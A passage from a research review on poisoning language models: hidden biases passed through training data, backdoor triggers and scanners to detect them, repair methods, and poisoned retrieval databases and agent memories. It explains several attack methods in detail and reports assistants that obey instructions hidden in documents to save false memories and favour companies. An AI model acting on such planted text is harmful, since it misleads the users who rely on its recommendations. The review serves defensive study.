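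The usual explanation is that changing the teacher's preferences also slightly changes which numbers it produces. For a student that started from the same weights, the easiest way to match those numbers is a similar change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that most of the effect comes from the few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

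The effect extends beyond animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions when both were copies of the same Qwen model. But a student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

Even with a shared base model, the effect can be fragile. Many developers train a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of this add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones from its training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

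Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict part of this. They trained all the weights and found that a preference could transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though the effect was usually far weaker. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among them. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Most of these tests used a 160-million-parameter model.

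To exploit the original effect, an outsider would need to know which base model the victim will fine-tune, have a copy of it, and get the victim to train on data generated with that copy. This is possible with open models and public fine-tuning datasets. The attack works poorly against pretraining because the model starts from random weights that the attacker doesn't have.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that a bias can pass between models that don't share a base model. Their teacher model had a hidden preference for a person, country or religion and wrote short answers to ordinary instructions. They deleted every answer in which their filters found a hint of the preference, but students from several model families still picked it up.

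The researchers tried 11 defences that work on the data, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and having another model paraphrase every answer. None stopped the attack consistently. One defence used a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. It had caught every poisoned example in several more conventional attacks, but it flagged less than 6% in this one. Paraphrasing often weakened the preference without removing it. A version of the attack in which the poisoned model showed the preference only after a trigger also survived both paraphrasing and the language model check.

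However, most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, the attack's success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggers. Because clean data dilutes this attack, someone who publishes a complete fine-tuning dataset could use it, but someone who contributes a few hundred examples or posts comments on websites probably couldn't.

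For this reason, knowing who produced a fine-tuning dataset may protect a developer better than reading it. Examining the dataset as a whole might also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that recovered a teacher's hidden trait from its data by searching for a suitable prompt.

### Behaviour that never appears in the training text

Even a developer who knows the trigger can't always find poisoned text by searching the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to respond to secret prompts with secret responses, although neither appeared anywhere in the training text. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models' benchmark scores did not fall.

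Training on the secret prompt and response would move the model's weights in a certain direction, given by the gradient. The researchers searched for other text that would move the weights in nearly the same direction, and planted that text instead. They wanted dataset owners to be able to prove that someone had trained a model on their data. Because the secret responses were random, a model that had never seen the data would have only about a 0.04% chance of ranking a given response token among its top 20 predictions. A handful of matches is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on the data. Producing a few matches is much easier than making a model reliably carry out a harmful action.

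The attack is currently impractical for most outsiders. In *Winter Soldier*, a 2025 preprint, the attacker has to know how the victim's model splits text into tokens and what architecture it uses, then train a similar model to design the poison. The experiments covered models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and did not test whether the secrets survived post-training. Putting the secret directly into the training text worked better than the indirect method.

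The poison was a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality, so a developer could have removed it all without knowing the secret. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that further work could make such text harder to spot, but nobody has yet shown that fluent documents can plant a secret this way.

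## Can a poisoned model be recognised and repaired?

People who download a finished model can rarely inspect its training data, and data filters miss some poison even when a developer uses them. Users therefore have to test the model itself, without knowing what would trigger a backdoor or what it would do. A tester who knew the trigger could enter it and watch for odd behaviour, and one who knew the behaviour could look for it across many inputs. A tester who knows neither might enter the trigger by chance and still miss the result, for example if the model put a subtle flaw into a program. Published methods differ mainly in how much the tester must already know.

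### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither the trigger nor examples of the behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, and the model continues with text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks each token. Models fine-tuned on poisoned examples often reproduce those examples, trigger included.
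2. It groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model reacts as if to a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
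4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious:

score(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate x. Attention sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a poisoned model, the prompt's tokens attend very little to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. A request for a poem has many possible openings, but a backdoor that always produces the same sentence puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. With 1,000 equally likely tokens the entropy is 6.9, and with 99% of the probability on one token and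 1% on another it is about 0.06. D is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. The multipliers γ, δ and ζ weight the measurements.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner caught 36 of them (88%). In the other six, it produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Even at a 1% rate, scanning a public repository where one model in 1,000 was poisoned would flag about 11 clean models for every poisoned one caught.

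The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. For one Llama model, the best candidate shared little more than one character with the real trigger, yet it set off the backdoor every time. In some cases the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of the backdoor's hostile reply. The automatic check rejected the fragment because it didn't change the model's answers, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious.

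The researchers also ran two earlier scanners on the fixed-phrase models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model copies them more easily than usual.

| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
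| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers told it the exact phrase to look for. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner differ by only about one model in each of the two larger families. BAIT's percentages also fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12, so the comparison may not cover exactly the same models.

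### Where the scanner may fail

The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, the researchers changed the multipliers in the score and replaced the final comparison with a program that finds security flaws, so a tester still has to guess what kind of behaviour to check for.

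Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that the method assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and does not extend to triggers that are scattered or move around. An attacker could also train the backdoor to ignore near misses, so that partial triggers would help the scanner less.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors from pretraining. Their models learned the fixed phrase from about 2,600 fine-tuning examples, half of them poisoned, which are ideal conditions for memorisation. A model would memorise a few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus much less strongly, and later training could make it forget their wording while keeping the behaviour. The prompt used to make a model leak its training data also imitates a chat, but poisoned web documents need not look like one. Hu and colleagues, for example, planted their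 most persistent command with ordinary prose. Running the scanner on Hu and colleagues' finished agents could directly test whether it detects such backdoors.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes in 2024 to accurately distinguish harmful from normal behaviour in backdoored models. Bullwinkel's team objects that this method needs prompts that trigger the backdoor, which an auditor doesn't have. A probe could still help monitor a model in use, because the attacker would then supply the trigger.

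Anthropic built one probe direction from six questions. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use this direction to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the models' activations along it while they ran worked no better than pushing them along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. A direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's 2024 result.

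Hughes and colleagues found that the direction associated with a backdoor often differed from the one associated with the same behaviour in general, which is a reason to doubt that general probes will transfer to new backdoors. For instance, a probe trained on ordinary compliance with harmful requests might miss compliance caused by a trigger.

### Searching when the behaviour is known

Hughes and colleagues assumed a tester who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some complied with harmful requests, some labelled harmful requests as safe, and others became negative, either in general or about one person.

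They first tried gradient-based search, which repeatedly changes a few tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely. It never found a planted trigger, but it did find general jailbreaks, which are strings that defeat a model's safety training without any backdoor.

A simple look-up did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and tried each on about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This shows that a tester could often recognise the trigger once it was on the list, but not that they could find it. A tester could try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 by generating 15 million answers, but trying every three-token string would be impossible.

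A string that produces the behaviour isn't proof of a backdoor either. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. To separate triggers from accidental jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the input affects the link between the model's weights and its refusals:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x  and  ρ(c) = σ₁(with candidate c) / σ₁(without it)

B is how strongly the activations point in the direction associated with refusing, θ is the weights, and x is the input. σ₁ is the largest singular value of M, or its greatest effect in any one direction. Planted triggers usually cut σ₁ by at least a fifth, while most accidental jailbreaks did not. The cutoff for ρ was 0.70 in the method but 0.80 for this result, so other researchers should check the cutoff on new models.

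### Triggers that are meanings

A backdoor can also respond to a subject or situation, however the user words it. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to comply with harmful requests that referred to a particular US politician. The names of two other politicians, which were not in the poisoned data, also triggered the backdoor in up to 97% of tests. This leakage gives testers more chances to find the backdoor, but makes it harder to work out what the attacker intended.

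In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known reply and tried to find the subject that triggers it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often label, such as "fruit". For a batch of harmless prompts, they calculated which features would make the reply more likely if strengthened. In a more elaborate version, they searched for a small combination of features that produced the reply on many prompts, then read those features' labels.

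This method recovered the triggers of three simple backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including one that needed a prompt mentioning both fruit and snow sports. It failed in more realistic tests. When the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, the method found ways to make the model warn about bananas, but no readable link to peanuts. It also struggled with an ordinary Llama model's knowledge of the moons of Mars. A feature related to Mars reached the top ten, among unrelated features, at only one of the three layers the researchers checked.

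Qin and colleagues consider their positive results weak evidence because the simple backdoors may have been easy cases. Each always produced the same reply, and the replies were related to the triggers. The failures are also limited evidence, because a better method might succeed on the same models.

### Blind audits

An audit is a stronger test if the person searching doesn't know what a colleague has planted. Qin and colleagues ran a small version in which Hua trained a model with a secret trigger and Qin had to find it, knowing only the fixed reply it produced. The search produced a mixed list of features, including astrology, divine guidance, medical conditions and email. Qin wrote prompts combining them in different ways and worked out that the backdoor needed both astrology and prophetic language.

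This success involved one model and one auditor, who knew exactly which reply to explain. Someone auditing for a planted objective, such as secretly favouring a company, would first have to discover the objective. It might produce different actions in every conversation, so the auditor would have no fixed reply to work back from.

Auditors can also question the model. Hughes and colleagues mention systems in which a trusted model questions a suspect one, and work showing that some compromised models report having been modified. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) cites a finding that backdoored models agree with statements that their behaviour depends on an unusual feature of the user's message. Questioning takes little effort, but the auditor should put the same questions to clean models, since a model may agree with almost anything. A model's report that it was modified also wouldn't identify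 the trigger.

### Testing for an untriggered bias

An untriggered bias has no trigger to recover, so the tester has to choose the right subject to ask about and decide what an unbiased answer would be. For facts, they can check the answers against a reference work, which would quickly expose the poisoned model that claimed Texas was smaller than California.

Opinions have no correct answer, so the tester needs a reference model. A tester who can see only written answers could adapt the comparison of swapped names that Zhang and colleagues used:

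1. Write many different questions that ask the model to choose between brands A and B.
2. Ask each question with A named first and again with B named first, since the order of the names can affect the choice.
3. Record how often the model chooses A in each order, as a₁ when A comes first and a₂ when it comes second.
4. Repeat the test on a reference model and compare the preferences.

The calculation is:

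preference for A = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − 50%

effect of order = (a₁ − a₂)/2

Suppose the suspect model chooses A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The average is 70%, so its preference for A is 20 percentage points above an even 50% split, and order moves the rate 10 points above or below that average. If the reference model's preference for A is 5 points, there is a 15-point difference to explain.

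A tester needs many answers to detect a small bias. The shift that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model after fine-tuning was about 3 points. For a difference of that size to be twice its standard error, the tester would need roughly 2,200 independent answers from each model. Asking one question thousands of times would not be enough, because it would measure only the model's response to that wording.

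The weak point of this test is the reference model. Another company's model may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, and the comparison would then miss the bias. It may also have trained on different honest reviews, so the two models would differ even without poison. The test can therefore show that two models have different preferences, but not that someone planted one of them.

Some questions can reveal bias without a reference model because they contain all the relevant information. Qin and colleagues give the example of a model that favours job applicants of a certain nationality. A tester could submit the same application twice, changing only the nationality, and any consistent difference in the model's responses would be a bias, whatever its origin.

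Choosing which subjects to test is harder. There are about 50 million ways to pair 10,000 brands, and a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce half a million false alarms. It makes more sense to start with subjects where someone has a strong motive to interfere, such as elections, medicines and expensive products.

A strong bias can stay hidden until someone asks about its subject. Hughes and colleagues trained models to be negative about one famous person, with no special wording in the prompts. In the strongest case at each model size, 55–100% of the answers that discussed that person were negative. The training also tended to raise scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. However, they measured the shifts against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which the tester in their scenario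 doesn't have.

### Clean training and unlearning

Clean training weakens some backdoors and leaves others nearly intact, and an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check which has happened. The training method also matters. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains only a small add-on called an adapter. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found it notably ineffective at removing backdoors. They argue that this is mainly because the changes LoRA makes are too weak, rather than because the adapter is small.

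Targeted unlearning trains the model directly against the backdoor. If the owner knows the trigger, they can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally, as in *Simulate and Eliminate*. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead flags suspicious inputs automatically, then trains the model to move away from its old answers to them. How well this works depends on flagging the right inputs.

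Other methods try to remove an unknown backdoor by using a known one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender implants a dummy backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors share some internal mechanisms, removing the dummy should also weaken the original. *Backdoor Collapse* uses a similar approach and reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% afterwards. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the dummy produces the same kind of response as the unknown backdoor, so the defender still needs some idea of what the attacker's backdoor makes the model do.

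### The methods behind the November 2026 reports

In November 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that researchers could disarm backdoors before they fire. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), describes three methods:

- One method cleans a LoRA adapter by finding the directions in its weights that carry the backdoor and removing them. It cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%.
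- Another is for use during fine-tuning. It steers the harmful behaviour into a separate block of the model, which the developer switches off before release. In most tests on four model families, attack success fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%.
- The last, by Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, repairs a finished model whose trigger is unknown.

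Li and Kim make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Within each pair, they train one copy on clean data and the other on the same data plus a backdoor of their own, using a different trigger and behaviour each time. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's leaves a change Δᵢ that comes mostly from the new backdoor. They then score each small component j of the model:

sⱼ = average size of Δᵢⱼ + λ · average agreement in direction between pairs

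Components with high scores changed a lot, and in similar ways, across different backdoors. Li and Kim reset these components to random values because they expect the original backdoor to depend on them too. They then restore the model's fluency with about 200 clean examples. They reset 3% of the candidate components in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter one.

The table shows attack success averaged over five kinds of backdoor. The triggers made the models either change the sentiment of an answer or refuse a harmless request.

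| Model and behaviour | No repair | 200 clean examples alone | Li and Kim's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, sentiment | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| 13 billion parameters, sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion parameters, refusal | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

The repaired models kept most of their ordinary abilities. But one backdoor still worked a quarter of the time in the larger model, which would be dangerous if it made an agent run commands. In one test, scoring components only by the size of their change worked about as well as using the full score (10.3% attack success against 10.7%), so the agreement between pairs contributed little there. Li and Kim used models from 2023 that had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to current models or to poisoning during pretraining.

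### Where is the backdoor in the weights?

Weight editing works only if the defender edits the right part of the model. Li and Kim traced their backdoors to the MLP layers, which transform each token's activations separately. Undoing the poisoned changes to these layers removed the backdoor, but undoing the changes to the attention layers did not. The backdoor was also spread across many blocks of the model, and it survived unless they undid the changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks.

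*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) cites work that suppressed a backdoor by removing about 3% of a model's attention heads. That seems to conflict with Li and Kim's result, but they undid only what the poisoning had changed and left the original attention layers in place. Those layers might still carry information about the trigger to the MLP layers, so removing whole heads could break the backdoor even if the heads don't store it.

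Different behaviours may also be stored differently. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from their models, which cut the success of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10% but lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. But when they removed 90% of the model's parts, the success rate for negative sentiment rose from 46% to 61–81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

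Cleaning only an adapter can leave a backdoor elsewhere in the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes one stored in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers at the start of processing. It survived two repair methods because neither changed that layer.

The owner has more options if the backdoor is in the adapter. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) realigns a suspect adapter with the trusted model it was made for, and can calculate the correction within 20 seconds. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports removing backdoors on at least 99.9% of new prompts by cutting out a small part of the adapter. But this worked cleanly only with adapters trained in a special sparse form, which an attacker has no reason to use.

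An owner who can't tell whether a model is poisoned also needs a repair that does little harm to a clean one. *Plato's Form* (2026) applied its repair method to clean models, and the models kept their performance.

### Does a repair last?

A low attack success rate straight after a repair may not last. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), removing a single direction from each part of a poisoned adapter cut attack success to 0% in models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. However, the paper treats the backdoor as suppressed rather than erased, and examines when it can be reactivated.

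This matters because companies often fine-tune the open models they download. A repository could repair a model, test it and publish it as safe, and a customer's own training might then restore the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a repair that edits the model's weights once the defender has identified the trigger, but leaves to future work whether the repair survives later training. Developers of repair methods should report attack success both immediately after the edit and after further clean training.

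### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch on clean data removes everything the model learned from the poisoned documents. But the developer has to find those documents first, or the new model will learn from them too. Retraining is also expensive, because it repeats all of pretraining.

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could restart from one saved before the poison appeared. This would save little training if the poison were scattered through the pretraining corpus. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the first would appear, on average, after only 0.4% of the training. Poison in the fine-tuning data takes much less retraining to remove, because the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only post-training. Someone who downloaded a poisoned fine-tuned model can often go back to the model it was fine-tuned from.

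### Planting harmless backdoors as a test

Developers could find out how vulnerable their models are by poisoning them harmlessly, an approach that earlier researchers proposed and Zhang and colleagues endorse. A developer would add controlled backdoors to a large pretraining run at several poison rates, then check which ones still worked after all training was complete. The test would use the developer's real data, model size and post-training, none of which outside researchers can reproduce.

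For example, a developer could link several meaningless triggers to different harmless phrases and plant them in 50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 documents. Testing the model after every training stage would show how many documents it needed to learn a backdoor and which stage weakened it. If the documents entered through ordinary web pages, the test would also cover crawling and filtering. Adding them directly to the corpus would be simpler but test only the training.

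The same model could be used to test scanners. Zhang and colleagues suggest using harmless backdoors as a benchmark for detection, and the developer could keep the triggers secret from the scanning team. This would show whether a method such as Microsoft's can find poison from pretraining in a model of commercial size.

A meaningless trigger linked to a fixed phrase is among the easiest things to implant, so its survival would not show that a complex attack would succeed. The developer would also need harder tests, such as a harmless command that an agent has to run in the right situation. Bias that appears without a trigger is difficult to test this way. If the test used an invented brand, there would be no honest reviews to offset the planted ones, and the result would exaggerate the effect. Planting a preference for a real brand would mislead the model's users, so developers could limit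 that experiment to smaller models that they never release.

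## How does a poisoned memory store differ from poisoned training data?

A poisoned note in a memory store is easier to plant and to remove than a backdoor in a model's weights. One web page or email can be enough to plant it, and it can affect the next conversation.

### From saved text to answer

With a memory store, software saves text, later selects the parts that seem useful for a new question, and puts them into the model's input along with the question.

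According to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT simply places every saved memory in the model's input. Other systems use a second model to pick the relevant notes.

A database of millions of documents is too large for that, so the software usually selects by similarity. A program called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, mostly used this score:

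S(Q, T) = f_Q(Q) · f_T(T)

One encoder turns the question into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each stored text. To score a text, the software multiplies its list by the question's list, number by number, and adds up the results. It then gives the model the texts with the highest scores, often the top five. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking never checks whether a text can be trusted.

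### Where hostile text gets in

An attacker can reach a document database by editing a Wikipedia page, publishing a website or, as an insider, adding a file to a company's own collection. Reaching an agent's notes is less direct, because the agent has to write the note itself. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways this happens:

- The agent obeys an instruction to remember something, which may be hidden in a page or email it is reading.
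- Its standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and a false claim looks useful.
- The software condenses a long session into notes and mixes the user's words with text from outside.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that an attacker slipped in.

For the attack to work, the agent must save the text, the software must retrieve it later, and the model must act on it:

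P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Published success rates often cover only one of these steps, so a rate near 100% may say little about what users would experience.

### Poisoned databases and shared memories

Zou and colleagues planted false answers to 100 questions in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, using five texts per question. With the smallest database, built from Wikipedia, Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer 97% of the time. Each planted text had to resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved and also support the false answer. Texts that only resembled the question led to the planted answer 3% of the time. False articles written with no attempt to improve retrieval led to it 69% of the time.

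The five planted texts made up less than 0.0002% of that database, but this share matters little because the software retrieved only five texts per question, and nearly all of them were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. A question that many correct texts answer should therefore be harder to poison than an obscure one.

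A store can also contain a backdoor. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) searched for trigger phrases that move a request into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the nearest records are the planted ones. They tested driving, question-answering and healthcare agents with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. With the trigger present, the agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time, and the full attack succeeded 63% of the time. Without it, performance fell by less than 1%. The attack required write access to the store and a trigger in the victim's request.

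The MINJA attack, described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), removes both requirements. It needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker sends requests worded so that the agent writes records linking one item to another. On average, 98.2% of these requests produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later requests about the chosen item went wrong. A shopping agent running on GPT-4o switched to the attacker's product 98.9% of the time. Separate memories for each user would block this attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

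Harmless records weakened the attack in one case. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate against an agent for hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but its success rate against the shopping agent stayed above 96%. They suggest that the hospital requests were short and similar, so the agent was more likely to retrieve harmless records instead of poisoned ones.

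### One exposure, many later sessions

In 2026, researchers began to measure all three steps on current models. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, so that an assistant reading one would save a false memory about its user. When the assistants managed their own memory, the rate at which they saved false preferences and beliefs ranged from 64% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5.

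When the user's question was related to the false memory, a separate model retrieved the memory at least 90% of the time, and the assistants then acted on it 42–85% of the time. For unrelated questions, these rates were 3–8% and 0–6%. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of tests with related questions and at most 1% with unrelated ones. It also worked in 24 of 25 trials on the public websites of both ChatGPT and Claude, but the researchers chose those trials from attacks that had already succeeded, so this result is not an estimate of the usual success rate.

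How often memory poisoning succeeds depends on the design of the memory as well as the model. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model. OpenClaw saves cautiously and reads its memory only if it runs a search, while Hermes saves freely and loads its notes at the start of every session. Multiplying the rates at which poisoned notes were saved and later used for each kind of attack, then averaging, gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes.

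*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through long series of tasks with five memory systems. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, another model first tuned the hostile text to the memory system.

| Memory system | Poison saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on, after tuning |
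|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

These agents started with empty memories, which favours the attacker. In another test, the agents did four kinds of work and began with notes from about 50 harmless conversations. They acted on the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never when they used Letta. However, 45% of the runs with Memora included at least one harmful action.

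### Defences

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 84% of attacks that contained an obvious instruction or pattern, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that a content filter blocked none of 360 false memories. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters that check memories as they are saved did much worse against attacks subtler than direct corruption, such as notes that are harmful only in combination.

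Instructions to distrust outside text help some models. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often models saved false preferences and beliefs to memory. Carefully tuned instructions cut the rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5, but it rose to 15.2% when the attacker adapted to the instructions. For Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

A more promising approach records where each note came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confident-sounding false note can earn high trust from its wording. It therefore caps a note's trust at that of its source:

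trust = min(trust in source, trust in content)

In tests on small models, a source check in *Forget to Improve* (2026) cut the success rate of planted notes from over 60% to 3%, though it was less effective when the notes' origins were forged. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes another method, which also reduces trust in notes as they age. Reducing trust with age would not stop an attacker who plants a note just before the victim's request.

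Source checks can also cause problems. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested them on six models and found that merging trusted and untrusted notes could make the system treat the user's own statements as untrusted. The assistant then asked for the same details again.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

The clearest evidence of attempts to poison assistants' memory outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft's February 2026 report on recommendations. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found at least 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, intended to make an assistant remember a company favourably.

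Most of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts were meant to save whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory. All the companies were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Free tools for adding such buttons were marketed as a way to get more mentions from AI assistants.

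Microsoft observed attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text or whether any later recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who spends millions on a supplier planted in an assistant's memory is hypothetical. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its Copilot.

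Pulipaka and colleagues' results make it plausible that some of the attempts using buttons succeeded, although their study hid the instructions in documents. A request from a button arrives as the user's own message, so the assistant may have less reason to distrust it.

### The same preference by different routes

Suppose a printer supplier wants AI assistants to recommend it to office managers. It could post favourable comparisons in comments across the web and wait for a developer to train on them. It could have to try posting on millions of pages, and fine-tuning on clean data might then remove most of the effect, as it did in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

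The supplier could instead publish a useful fine-tuning dataset with a few altered examples, the method Chaudhari and colleagues used to promote a VPN service. A developer would still have to choose that dataset.

The memory routes take effect faster than poisoned training data. A few web pages that rank well for "best office printer" could affect answers as soon as a search engine lists them. A button on the supplier's website could plant a note that affects one manager's next request. If a company's purchasing agent keeps a shared memory, one dishonest user could influence what it buys for everyone.

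| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned documents or web pages | Poisoned saved notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | Text that the software can retrieve | Notes about a user, or an agent's records |
| How soon it acts | After the next training run, often months later | Once the database or search engine includes the text | In the next conversation that uses the note |
| Who is affected | Anyone who raises the subject or supplies the trigger | Anyone whose assistant retrieves the text | One user, or everyone who shares the memory |
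| Can someone read it? | The training text, if the developer kept it, but not the weights | Yes | Usually |
| How to delete it | Retrain the model, or edit the weights with uncertain results | Remove or block the text | Delete the note and its copies |
| Does a new model version remove it? | Only if the developer trains it without the poison and doesn't start from the old weights | No | No |

A new model may respond differently to a note already in memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested models with related questions, GPT-5.4 acted on 42% of the false preferences and beliefs it was given, and GPT-5.5 acted on 54%.

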